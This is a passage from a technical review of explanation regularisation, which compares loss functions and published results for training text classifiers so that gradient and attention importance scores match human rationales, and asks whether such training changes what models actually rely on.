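| Events, ACE | 71.3 → 73.0 | 61.6 → 99.3 | 63.3 → 65.5 | 32.6 → 40.9 |
| Events, ERE | 85.8 → 86.6 | 51.6 → 99.8 | 44.4 → 51.8 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| Missing names | 64.3 → 64.7 | 52.3 → 98.2 | 68.8 → 95.6 | 60.4 → 61.8 |
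| Missing nouns | 42.8 → 43.1 | 47.8 → 99.1 | 45.2 → 97.1 | 57.4 → 60.4 |

The gains in F1 are small. On ACE, precision rose from 66.0% to 70.1% while recall fell from 77.5% to 76.1%. All four improvements passed a significance test, but the test compares the predictions of two trained models, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs.

The second column, which Ghaeini and colleagues call saliency accuracy, mainly shows that the optimisation worked, because the loss trains for it directly. The figures for ordinary training are more informative. On three of the four datasets, only about half of the marked words had a positive sum, roughly what chance would give. Yet the ordinary networks lost between 15% and 60% of their correct detections when the same words were removed, so they were using the words even though the sign of the sum hardly reflected it.

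The penalty barely worked on ACE at the decision layer, which holds one number per word position. The network also passes a second summary of the sentence to its output, and that summary had no penalty of its own. A trigger could therefore have a positive sum at the embedding through this second route while its number at the decision layer still counted against an event.

The word-removal check in the last column is better evidence because it is based on the predictions. On ACE, the ordinary network detected 77.5% of event sentences with their triggers and 52.2% without them. The penalised network detected 76.1% and 45.0%. It evidently depended more on the triggers, though it still detected nearly half of the sentences without them. Ghaeini and colleagues suggest that other words in a sentence also indicate an event. The two networks hardly differed on the missing names.

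A positive gradient on a word doesn't guarantee that the word affects the prediction enough to change it. In "Gul's resignation had been long expected", both networks gave "resignation" a high score but still predicted that the sentence contained no event.

### Why a large gradient is a poor target

Ross and colleagues had rejected the further step of requiring a large gradient on the rationale. Their plots of small two-dimensional classifiers show why, since the gradients of the probability are largest near the decision boundary and shrink with distance from it.

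A model with a single marked word shows how direct the conflict is. Let the word's input be 1 and its weight $w$, so that the correct label has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)w$:

| Weight $w$ | Probability $p$ | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 |

The gradient peaks at 0.224, where the probability is 0.82. A loss that rewards larger gradients would hold the probability there, while the cross-entropy keeps pushing it towards 1. The integrated gradients score keeps rising with the weight, but here it can't exceed 0.5, so it couldn't reach the target of 1 that Liu and Avci set for toxic words.

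Differentiating the logit removes the peak, because the gradient is then just $w$. But a target still fixes the scale of $w$. A loss that penalises any distance from a gradient of 1 pulls $w$ towards 1 and the probability towards 0.73, so it penalises confidence even when the model relies on the right word. The sign requirement avoids this conflict, because the gradient of a confident prediction can be tiny and still positive.

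The other way out is to normalise, so that the target concerns each token's share of the gradient in its text. Huang and colleagues divide the L1 norms by their total:

$$s_i = \frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|g_j\|_1}$$

With two classes, a confident prediction shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, which cancels when the rationale's gradient is divided by the total. A rationale that holds 80% of the gradient at a probability of 0.5 can therefore still hold 80% at 0.99, so the model can become more confident without increasing the penalty. With more classes, the factor doesn't cancel exactly, because the relative weights of the other classes also change with the prediction.

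Normalising hides the overall size of the gradients, so a model that responds to hardly any word can still give the rationale a 90% share. An unmarked shortcut inside a saturated unit also goes unnoticed, because its share is almost zero. In single precision, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17. The gradient of the probability may then be zero for every token, which makes the normalising division fail. Taking the gradient of the logit difference instead avoids this.

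### From ranking to equal shares

The mildest requirement on shares is that every rationale token should rank above every other token. Huang and colleagues call this the order loss:

$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i \in R} \min\Big(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j \notin R} s_j} - 1,\; 0\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of rationale tokens. Comparing each of them only with the largest unmarked share saves a lot of computation. A text of 200 tokens with 10 marked would otherwise need 1,900 comparisons instead of 10. The loss depends only on the ratio of two shares, which equals the ratio of the raw norms, so it would work just as well without the normalisation. It leaves room for an unmarked word like "but" to matter, as long as it matters less than the marked ones.

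A stricter loss moves all the weight to the rationale but lets the model divide it freely among the marked words. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Model Where to Attend*, developed this loss for aspect-based sentiment, where a review may praise a computer's performance and criticise its price, and the model has to judge one of the two. The rationale consists of the opinion words for that aspect, such as "satisfied". They take shares of the absolute dot product:

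$$\alpha_i = \frac{|g_i \cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |g_j \cdot x_j|} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{correction}} = -\sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i$$

The loss always lies between −1 and 0. At the paper's weight of 0.01, it changes the total loss by at most 0.01, so it can't overwhelm the task loss.

The strictest of these losses is what Huang and colleagues call the base loss. It encodes the assumption that all rationale words contribute equally and no other word contributes. With $k$ rationale tokens,

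$$L_{\text{base}} = \sum_{i \in R} \Big(s_i - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^2$$

The shares add up to 1, so when each marked token has $1/k$, the unmarked tokens have 0, even though the formula doesn't mention them. In the review of the riveting film, a word list would mark "painful" and "riveting". The base loss would then require half of the gradient on each, although the expert had scored "riveting" nine times higher.

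The gate loss is meant to soften this by stopping early. It assumes that only some of the marked words deserve more weight:

$$L_{\text{gate}} = B \sum_{i \in R} (s_i - 1)^2, \qquad B = 1 \text{ with probability } 1 - \sum_{i \in R} s_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

If the rationale already holds 90% of the gradient, the penalty applies only one time in ten. The penalty therefore acts mostly on texts where the rationale still has a small share of the gradient, and does less to equalize the gradients of the marked words.

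Huang and colleagues describe this as the base loss with a gate added, but the printed formula also changes the target from $1/k$ to 1. The two targets have opposite effects on a marked word that has more than its equal share. If two marked words have shares of 0.6 and 0.1, the base loss pulls the first down toward 0.5, while the printed gate loss pushes both up. Some of the difference between the two losses could therefore come from the target rather than the gate.

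Tokens A, B and C show how differently the losses judge the same gradients. Their L1 norms of 0.5, 3 and 1.5 give shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Their absolute dot products of 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 give shares of 0.33, 0.11 and 0.56. Lower values are better:

| Loss | B and C marked | A and B marked |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency Learning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Order | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gradient correction | −0.67 | −0.44 |
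| Gate, on average | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Base | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Only Saliency Learning favours A and B as the rationale, because it penalises C's negative gradient sum. The order loss is zero when the rationale is B and C, while the base loss still pushes them to be equal.

### Results when a word list supplies the rationales

Marking every training text by hand is expensive, so Huang and colleagues generated their rationales from word lists. For sentiment, they used 6,920 training sentences from film reviews and marked every word that the treebank's annotators had labelled as extremely positive or negative. At least one word was marked in 56.7% of the sentences, with an average of 0.85 per sentence. For ACE, where the model had to decide whether each token was an event trigger, they marked any word that had been a trigger at least once in the training data, an average of 4.66 words per sentence.

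They trained a convolutional network with each loss five times. These are the averages in per cent:

| Training | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, F1 | Event triggers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Saliency Learning | 84.9 | 85.1 | 70.4 |
| Integrated gradients with a target of 1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 70.3 |
| Base | 85.1 | 85.4 | 70.5 |
| Gate | 85.2 | 85.4 | 71.4 |
| Order | 86.2 | 86.2 | 71.5 |
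| Gate and order | 86.1 | 86.2 | 72.6 |

The two earlier methods barely beat ordinary training. The gains from the order loss are larger and differ significantly from those of the base loss on both tasks. The gate loss helped only on event triggers. This is expected, because most of the marked sentiment sentences had a single marked word, so there was nothing to equalise. For such a sentence, the base loss requires one word to hold the entire gradient.

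Huang and colleagues then deliberately damaged the ACE rationales. When they dropped 30% of the marks, the order loss kept most of its advantage, while the base loss fell almost to the level of ordinary training. When they marked extra words at random, performance with the gate loss fell by at most 0.6% with up to 15% false marks. The base loss was already worse than training without rationales before false marks reached 10%. Accurate marks thus seem to matter more for the stricter base loss.

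Under the base loss, the true triggers' share of the gradient first rose during training, then fell back after about 1,500 steps towards the average of all the listed words. Under the gate loss, it stayed high. Under the order loss, the people and things involved in an event, which the list didn't mark, kept more of the gradient than under the base loss. These results show that the losses shaped the guided score as intended, but they are weaker evidence about the losses' effect on the predictions.

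The results were sensitive to the details of the gate. On ACE, replacing the random gate with a fixed threshold gave an F1 of 71.1% when the penalty stopped at a rationale share of 0.7, but 69.8%, the same as ordinary training, when it stopped at 0.5.

The two word lists also contain different kinds of information. The sentiment list comes from labels for single words, which aren't available to a model trained only on whole sentences. The trigger list comes from the task's own training labels, so in principle the network could have learned the same information without the list. Any benefit from the trigger list probably came from making that information easier to learn.

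### Opinion words for one aspect

Cheng and colleagues used words marked in individual texts instead of a list. They added the gradient correction loss to two BERT-based models and tested them on four sets of laptop and restaurant reviews. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points and F1 by 0.1 to 8.7 points. Their F1 gives the positive, negative and neutral classes equal weight, so the larger gains may come from a few texts in a rare class. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

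They also tested the models on reviews with an added aspect whose sentiment was the opposite of the target's. The simpler model improved on these reviews in all four datasets, for example from 43.0% to 52.2% accuracy on one set of restaurant reviews. A model that judged the review as a whole would fail this test, so the improvement is evidence about the model's behaviour that doesn't depend on any importance score.

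Marking 10% of the training texts, about 150, produced much of the effect on the scores. When the simpler model saw only the five top-ranked words of a laptop review, its accuracy was 33.7% after ordinary training, 42.2% after training with 10% of the texts marked, and 59.7% with all of them marked. As with other training methods, this compares different models as well as different scores. Agreement with the marked opinion words measures plausibility, though Cheng and colleagues also count it as a measure of faithfulness.

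The dot product is an awkward choice for BERT because layer normalisation makes a word's score almost exactly the negative of its position's score. A loss that increases the absolute score of "satisfied" therefore increases the absolute score of its position by almost the same amount.

### Distance losses

Recent work mostly treats the human marks as numbers and minimises a distance between them and the importance scores. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compare several distances. If $a_i$ is the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ is its mark, the mean squared and mean absolute errors are

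$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - z_i)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - z_i|$$

Both losses give every marked token a target of 1 and every other token a target of 0. The base loss makes the same assumption, except that it requires the marked tokens to share a fixed total. If the $a_i$ are shares, two marked tokens can't both reach 1, so these losses need scores that can reach 1 for several tokens at once.

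The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares shares with shares. Dividing the marks by their number $k$ gives each rationale token a target of $1/k$, so that

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i \in R} \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{1/k}{s_i}$$

The divergence has the same target as the base loss but penalizes neglect of a marked word much more heavily. If two marked words have shares of 0.98 and 0.02, the derivative with respect to the smaller share has a magnitude of 0.96 for the base loss and 25 for the divergence. If the list marked the neglected word by mistake, the largest correction goes to the wrong word. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies these distances to attention weights instead of gradients, and also tries the divergence in the opposite direction. That version becomes infinite if the model gives any weight to a token with a target of zero, so every target must be positive.

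Joshi and colleagues tested six losses on gradient-times-input scores for BigBird, a transformer that accepts long texts, with rationales marked separately for each training text. On film reviews from the training source, all six gave accuracies between 94.1% and 94.6%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training. They differed more on other reviews, such as restaurant reviews, where accuracy was 94.6% with the absolute error, 92.2% with the squared error, 88.0% with the order loss and 92.1% with ordinary training. The order loss had succeeded with word lists but did poorly here. However, its results varied by 6.4 points over three training runs, and it had the highest average of the six on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

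Joshi and colleagues suggest that the absolute error did best on sentiment because it strikes a balance between most of the other losses, which force equal importance on words that differ in importance, and the order loss, which gives too weak a signal. The formulas don't quite support this. For a deviation of 0.1, the absolute error is 0.1 and the squared error only 0.01, so the absolute error is stricter near the target. It also pulls an unmarked word's importance towards zero with the same force however little remains. This constant pull may be why it did best, if it removes many small dependencies on words outside the rationale.

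Some of the six losses are more alike than their names suggest. The Huber loss switches from a squared to an absolute error when the average deviation reaches 1. This almost never happens with scores between 0 and 1, so the loss is in practice half the squared error. The printed formulas for binary cross-entropy and the divergence are identical when every mark is 0 or 1, since both become the sum of $-\log a_i$ over the marked tokens, divided by $n$. Neither penalises scores on unmarked tokens, so giving every token a score of 1 would minimise both. Yet their F1 scores on the sentence-pair task were 79.1% and 73.7%. Either the code differs from the formulas or chance played a large part, as the results for the divergence varied by 4.8 points.

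Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, use the divergence to train classifiers on English posts and on posts that mix Hindi and English. The extra loss applies only to harmful posts. With gradient-times-input as the guided score, F1 stayed at 0.82 on the English posts and rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on the mixed ones. With integrated gradients, F1 rose by 0.01 on both. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the training also makes the scores more plausible and more faithful, but they report no agreement or deletion results for the ordinary model, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that on images with planted shortcuts, losses on importance scores improved agreement with the rationale more than they changed the models' behaviour.

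*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) avoids gradients in the rationale loss by using a second network to score the tokens. A cross-entropy loss trains this network to match the human marks, which requires no second derivatives. The classifier receives only the highest-scoring tokens. But because the scores come from the second network, they can't show how the classifier uses the tokens it receives.

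### Where the targets come from

For sentiment, a word list can be nearly as useful as rationales marked on each text. Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual rationales with words from two published sentiment lists and kept the absolute error. Accuracy on product reviews was 92.0% with either. On restaurant reviews it was 94.1% with the lists and 94.6% with individual rationales, and on long film reviews it was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with individual rationales. They suggest that a list contains general knowledge about sentiment, while individual rationales partly reflect the films and phrasing of the training reviews.

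The lists did worse on artificial sentences that test single abilities, such as handling negation or a change of names. Of the models that Joshi and colleagues trained with rationales from the lists, only one failed less often on average than a model trained the ordinary way, and the score guided in its training was attention, not a gradient. A list marks "good" the same way in "good" and "not good", so a model can't learn from it what the negation does.

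Lists also work poorly for classes that share a vocabulary. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gives the example of requests to set an alarm and requests to check one. "Alarm" is typical of both classes, so a target that emphasises it does not help separate them. The useful word in a request to check an alarm is "check". The researchers found the same problem with targets from LIME. The words that LIME scored as most important overlapped most between the classes that an ordinary model already confused.

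Their alternative takes the targets from a large language model. They give it the task instructions and the full list of classes, mask random sets of words, and record how its confidence in the correct label changes. A linear fit to these changes gives each word a score. They combine these scores with those from LIME and integrated gradients, then train a small classifier with a squared-distance penalty that pulls its own normalised integrated gradients towards the combined scores. This needs no annotators and can produce a separate target for every text. However, the targets reflect which words the larger model responds to, so if that model relies on a shortcut, the small classifier will learn to give the shortcut a high score too.

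## Whether the model relies on the rationale or only appears to

Training on human rationales, or explanation regularisation, is based on the premises that the score reflects how much the model relies on each token and that the extra loss changes the score. If both are true, the loss should also change what the model relies on.

The first premise must hold for the model after training. A score can track reliance in every ordinary model and still fail in a model trained on that score, because the training favours any change that improves the score, whether or not reliance changes too. Fel and colleagues warn of the same risk when researchers penalise a model's internal representations, because the training can undermine the method they use to observe the model.

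### Large gradients without an effect

A function of two inputs shows how far a gradient and an effect can differ. Let $m$ be 1 if a review contains a shortcut, let $r$ be 1 if it contains the rationale word, and let the logit be

$$S(m, r) = 4m + 0.01\,\sin\!\big(3600\,(r - 1)\big)$$

When both words are present, the gradient is 4 for the shortcut and 36 for the rationale word, so the rationale accounts for 90% of the total. But removing the rationale word changes the logit by at most 0.01, while removing the shortcut lowers it by 4. For this model, the order loss would be zero and the base loss only 0.01. This is the reverse of the problem with the tanh unit, which had a large effect but almost no gradient.

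Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, deliberately made importance scores misleading by adding a component to trained BERT models that barely affects the predictions but dominates the gradients. The altered models made the same predictions as the originals on 99% of short film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs. But on the film reviews, the word with the highest gradient-times-input score was a stop word (a very common word such as "the") 97% of the time, up from 14%. Another classifier distinguished surgeons from physicians partly by gender. Gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token before the alteration and 56% below it afterwards.

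Gradient-times-input is already a doubtful score for BERT, but the alteration also distorted the gradient norm. When Wang and colleagues used the norm to find words whose replacement would change the prediction, the search tried stop words first. Integrated gradients were mostly unaffected. A stop word had the top score in 10% of the film reviews both before and after the alteration, although a stronger version raised this to 47%. LIME should be unaffected because it uses only the predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore advise using several methods that differ as much as possible.

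Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used a method closer to explanation regularisation. They continued to train image networks with the task loss plus the squared distance between the heatmap and a mask. Others use the same kind of loss to teach a model the right reasons, but here the mask marked the frame of the picture, where there is usually nothing to see. On two of the three networks, the heatmaps mostly moved to the frame. Accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points.

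In another version, they penalised the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, then tested whether the network still used them. Disturbing the pixels in the order of the original heatmap hurt the altered network almost exactly as much as the original one. Following the altered heatmap hurt it less than a random order did. The penalty had lowered the scores of those regions, but the network evidently still relied on them. (The score in this test was Grad-CAM, which combines the activations and gradients of a late layer, so it isn't an input gradient.)

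The researchers in both studies set out to make the scores misleading, whereas explanation regularisation has no term that rewards or penalises a gap between score and reliance. There is some evidence that text models lose accuracy when they develop such a gap. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues trained the gradients of text models to mislead directly, without the added component, and accuracy dropped noticeably. Their main results show that gradients can misrepresent what a model's predictions rely on, but not that ordinary training would cause this.

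### Checking with scores that the loss never touched

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested what happens in ordinary training. They point out that earlier analyses had concentrated on the guided score, which the extra loss trains directly. They therefore guided one score at a time and compared it with others not used in the loss.

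They used BigBird, the transformer that Joshi and colleagues had also used, and trained it on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. An automatic rule chose the rationale tokens in each sentence, and the extra loss was the mean absolute error. They trained 15 models with different random seeds for each setting. The three guided scores were:

- Top-layer attention: the weights with which the last layer mixes the token vectors into the one vector that the classifier reads.
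- Attention rollout: an estimate of how much of each token reaches that vector, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.
- Gradient-times-input, with the sign removed.

Two more scores, ALTI and DecompX, served only as checks because they take too much time and memory to compute during training. Both split each token's vector into parts that come from different input tokens, and combine these parts over all the layers. They were the most faithful scores in deletion tests on the ordinary model.

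The table shows agreement with the rationales on held-out sentences from the training source. Each number is the probability, in per cent, that a rationale token ranks above another token, so random scores would give 50. "Joint" training adds the extra loss to the task loss, while "constrained" training forces the extra loss below a fixed limit.

| Training and guided score | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-times-input | ALTI | DecompX |
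|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Joint, gradient-times-input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, gradient-times-input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

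Under the joint loss, guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with the rationales, from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement changed by 0.3 points or less for rollout, gradient-times-input and DecompX. It rose by 5.5 points for ALTI, which is unsurprising because ALTI includes the top layer. Agreement also rose much less for the attention weights of the other layers, by 8 points in the layer just below the top and by about a point at most in the ten layers below that.

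Average agreement could stay the same even if the model had switched to different words, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared the word rankings directly. Two ordinary models with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.57 for attention, 0.75 for ALTI and 0.64 for DecompX. Between an ordinary model and one with guided attention, the correlations were −0.06, 0.72 and 0.64. Measured by ALTI and DecompX, guiding attention changed the model about as little as changing the seed did. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the extra loss in the top layer and kept using mostly the same words.

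Guiding gradient-times-input under the joint loss failed at the second premise instead. Its agreement rose only from 50.7 to 53.8, so the loss had hardly changed even the guided score. The choice of penalty weight partly explains this. Ferreira and colleagues tried weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the one with the lowest task loss, which favours weights that change the model little. When they raised the weight as far as 100, the extra loss approached its minimum but the task loss increased.

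Gradient-times-input was also an unpromising score to guide. It started at chance level, and its rankings in two ordinary models correlated at only 0.22. Layer normalisation may distort the score in BigBird, as it does in BERT.

### Forcing the scores to agree

To find out what happens when the guided score does move, Ferreira and colleagues turned the extra loss into a constraint. The model had to minimise the task loss $\ell$ while keeping the explanation loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ below a limit $b$:

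$$\min_\theta \; \ell(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest value that a model could reach when it trained on the explanation loss alone. In practice, the method replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that grows for as long as the model exceeds the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \ell(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) - b\big)$$

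The constraint raised the agreement of gradient-times-input to 81.5 and of rollout to 89.1, and this time the other scores rose too. Guiding rollout raised DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3. Constraining attention raised attention's own agreement to 87.6 but still left DecompX at 56.8. Enforcing the loss more strongly was therefore not enough, and the kind of score being constrained also mattered.

The result for gradient-times-input is less convincing than the one for rollout. Its own agreement rose by 31 points, but ALTI's rose by 16 and DecompX's by 7. Agreement for a version of DecompX that also includes the classifier's final step rose by only 3 points, from 58.5 to 61.3. Either gradient-times-input overstated the change in the model, or the other scores missed part of it.

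### Why one layer is easier to satisfy

Top-layer attention weighs vectors that the lower layers have already mixed. Suppose a classifier relies on "13", but the rationale is "service". In two lower layers, the position of "service" gives all its attention to "13", and the position of "13" attends only to itself. The top layer then gives all its attention to "service", which matches the rationale perfectly, although most of the information the classifier receives came from "13".

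Rollout exposes this. It assumes that each layer keeps half of the old vector, to allow for the residual connection, and takes the other half from the positions it attends to. For "service" and "13", in that order, the shares are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

(This leaves out the position the classifier reads, which also keeps part of its own vector.) The shortcut gets 75%, and changing only the top layer can't raise "service" to 100%, because the mixing happens below it.

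Ferreira and colleagues make the general argument with derivatives. Let $A_l$ be the mixing matrix of layer $l$, with the residual connection included. Rollout is the product $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$, and the product rule gives its derivative one term per layer:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\big(A_L \cdots A_1\big) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_L \cdots A_{l+1}\, \frac{\partial A_l}{\partial \theta}\, A_{l-1} \cdots A_1$$

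A loss on rollout therefore acts directly on the attention weights of every layer, while a loss on top-layer attention does so only on $A_L$. The top-layer loss reaches the lower layers indirectly, since $A_L$ depends on the vectors they produce, but training can minimize it without changing how those layers mix the words. Gradient-times-input also spans every layer.

A model can still satisfy such a score without relying on the rationale, as the altered classifiers of Wang and colleagues show. Rollout can also mislead because it ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, less than half the length of 0.2 contributed by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2.

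### The price in accuracy

If the model can satisfy the loss cheaply in one layer, doing so should cost little accuracy, and this is what happened. With constrained attention, F1 was 94.5% on test sentences from the training source, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training, and 90.6% on long film reviews, compared with 91.0%. The settings that moved the check scores most also cost the most:

| Test data | Average tokens | Ordinary | Joint, attention | Joint, gradient-times-input | Constrained, rollout | Constrained, gradient-times-input |
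|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (training source) | 25 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Amazon reviews of films and television | 107 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 168 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 288 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Long film reviews | 786 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

Guiding attention under the joint loss improved the average F1 on all four sets of out-of-domain reviews. The gain of 2.1 points on the long film reviews is only about 1.6 standard errors, and Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer runs generalising badly. The check scores barely moved in these models, so the gain is hard to explain by greater reliance on the rationale. A rise in out-of-domain accuracy therefore doesn't prove that explanation regularisation worked as intended.

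The most striking figure is the fall from 91.0% to 75.8% under constrained gradient-times-input. Ferreira and colleagues take the results as a sign that relying too heavily on rationale tokens harms generalisation. For this setting, though, their data suggest other explanations. Training was unstable, and only about one seed in three reached a low value on both losses, so they had to train extra models to get 15. The standard deviation on the long film reviews was 15.1 points, against 4.4 for ordinary training.

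The loss of F1 also grows steadily with the length of the text, from 3 points at 25 tokens to 15 at 786. Length may matter more here than subject, because the IMDB and long film reviews are about films, like the training sentences. On the long film reviews, the guided score's agreement with the rationales rose only from 58.1 to 61.6, and that of top-layer attention fell from 70.0 to 56.7. This is little evidence that the model relied too much on the rationale in the reviews it got wrong. On 50 short Yelp reviews, the guided score's agreement rose from 51.5 to 69.8, and F1 was 94.5%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. Fifty reviews are too few to establish a gain, but there is no sign of a collapse in F1.

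Constrained rollout is better evidence of a trade-off. All the check scores changed on the training source, and the results varied much less. F1 fell by 3.3 points on the training source and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other reviews. Making the model rely more on the rationale seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat in general, with no extra harm out of domain.

Ferreira and colleagues also could not use agreement with the rationales to identify the runs that would generalise. Across individual models, out-of-domain F1 had no clear relation to F1 on the training source, or to agreement with the rationales on either the training source or the out-of-domain reviews.

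### How much unmoved scores can prove

The conclusion that guided attention did not change the model's reliance also depends on the first premise, because it assumes that ALTI and DecompX would detect a change. *HullProbe* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It examined ship image classifiers trained with five methods meant to weaken shortcuts, with hull colour as a planted shortcut. For each of three kinds of importance score, including integrated gradients, the share that fell on the hull differed by at most 0.05 between the methods. When the researchers changed the hull's colour, the effect on the predictions differed by 0.27 between the methods. The scores located the shortcut but barely reflected how much each model depended on it, a problem that is especially likely when scores are expressed as shares.

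ALTI and DecompX did respond strongly to constrained rollout, so they can detect some changes in BigBird. However, both are computed partly from attention weights, which that constraint alters directly, so their response isn't fully independent evidence that the model had changed. The drop in accuracy is separate evidence that it had.

The experiment also covers only one task, sentiment, and one pretrained model. ALTI and DecompX couldn't handle the long film reviews, so the researchers could apply them out of domain only to the 50 Yelp reviews. A language model drafted the rationales for these reviews, and the researchers corrected them. Ferreira and colleagues think results on other tasks are unlikely to differ, because their questions concern the method itself, but they haven't tested this. Published replications on other tasks or models are hard to find.

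Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on the question only indirectly. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a study of image models, makes faithfulness a condition for training on importance scores, and notes that a model can give consistent explanations and still be just as sensitive to changes such as rotation. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) says that researchers usually target attention when they train BERT-like models on rationales, so the weakness Ferreira and colleagues found affects a common practice.

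*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) raised the weight of the extra loss from 0 to 100, and the overlap between attention and the rationales grew from 0.019 to 0.572. At a more moderate weight, removing the tokens with the highest attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.417. The trained model therefore uses those tokens, but a model trained without the extra loss may use them just as much while giving them little attention in its top layer. A fairer test would remove the same rationale words from both models' inputs and compare how far their predictions fall, as Ghaeini and colleagues did with event triggers.

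## Whether the penalties improve accuracy on new data

Sometimes researchers know that a shortcut will disappear or reverse in the new data, as with the grey squares of Decoy MNIST or the names planted in the film reviews that tested R4. A penalty that removes the shortcut then raises accuracy, provided the model can learn the task without the shortcut. More often, researchers have no particular shortcut in mind. They train the model on rationales that people marked in ordinary texts and hope it will do better on texts from another source. The evidence that this works is much weaker. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) review earlier attempts in *What to Learn, and How* and conclude that training on rationales has generally failed to improve accuracy significantly.

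### Reviews and sentence pairs from other sources

Joshi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used the wrong test data, because most tested only on data from the training source. They trained BigBird on short film-review sentences and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs.

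They guided three kinds of score: gradient-times-input, top-layer attention, and the output of UNIREX, a rationale extractor that learns to predict the marked words. Only the first puts a penalty on gradients. These are the averages over three training runs with the mean absolute error as the extra loss, in per cent (accuracy for reviews, F1 for sentence pairs):

| Guided score | Film sentences (training source) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (training source) | MNLI |
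|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the extra loss has little effect on data from the training source but can produce large gains on data from other sources. The averages for gradient-times-input and attention fit this conclusion, but three runs are very few. On the long film reviews, ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, against 1.3 for guided gradients, so one or two bad runs could account for most of the 5.7-point gain. Joshi and colleagues report the gains of guided gradients with the absolute error as significant, but recomputing their test from the published means and standard deviations gives a one-sided p-value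 between 0.11 and 0.15 on each of the three sets of reviews. Either they used more information than these figures contain, or the gains are less certain than reported.

The same calculation makes the e-SNLI results look better than reported. With gradient-times-input, five of the six losses raised F1 on the training source by more than 2.5 points, and the p-value for the squared error is about 0.02. But there are 18 combinations of score and loss, so a few such values could arise by chance.

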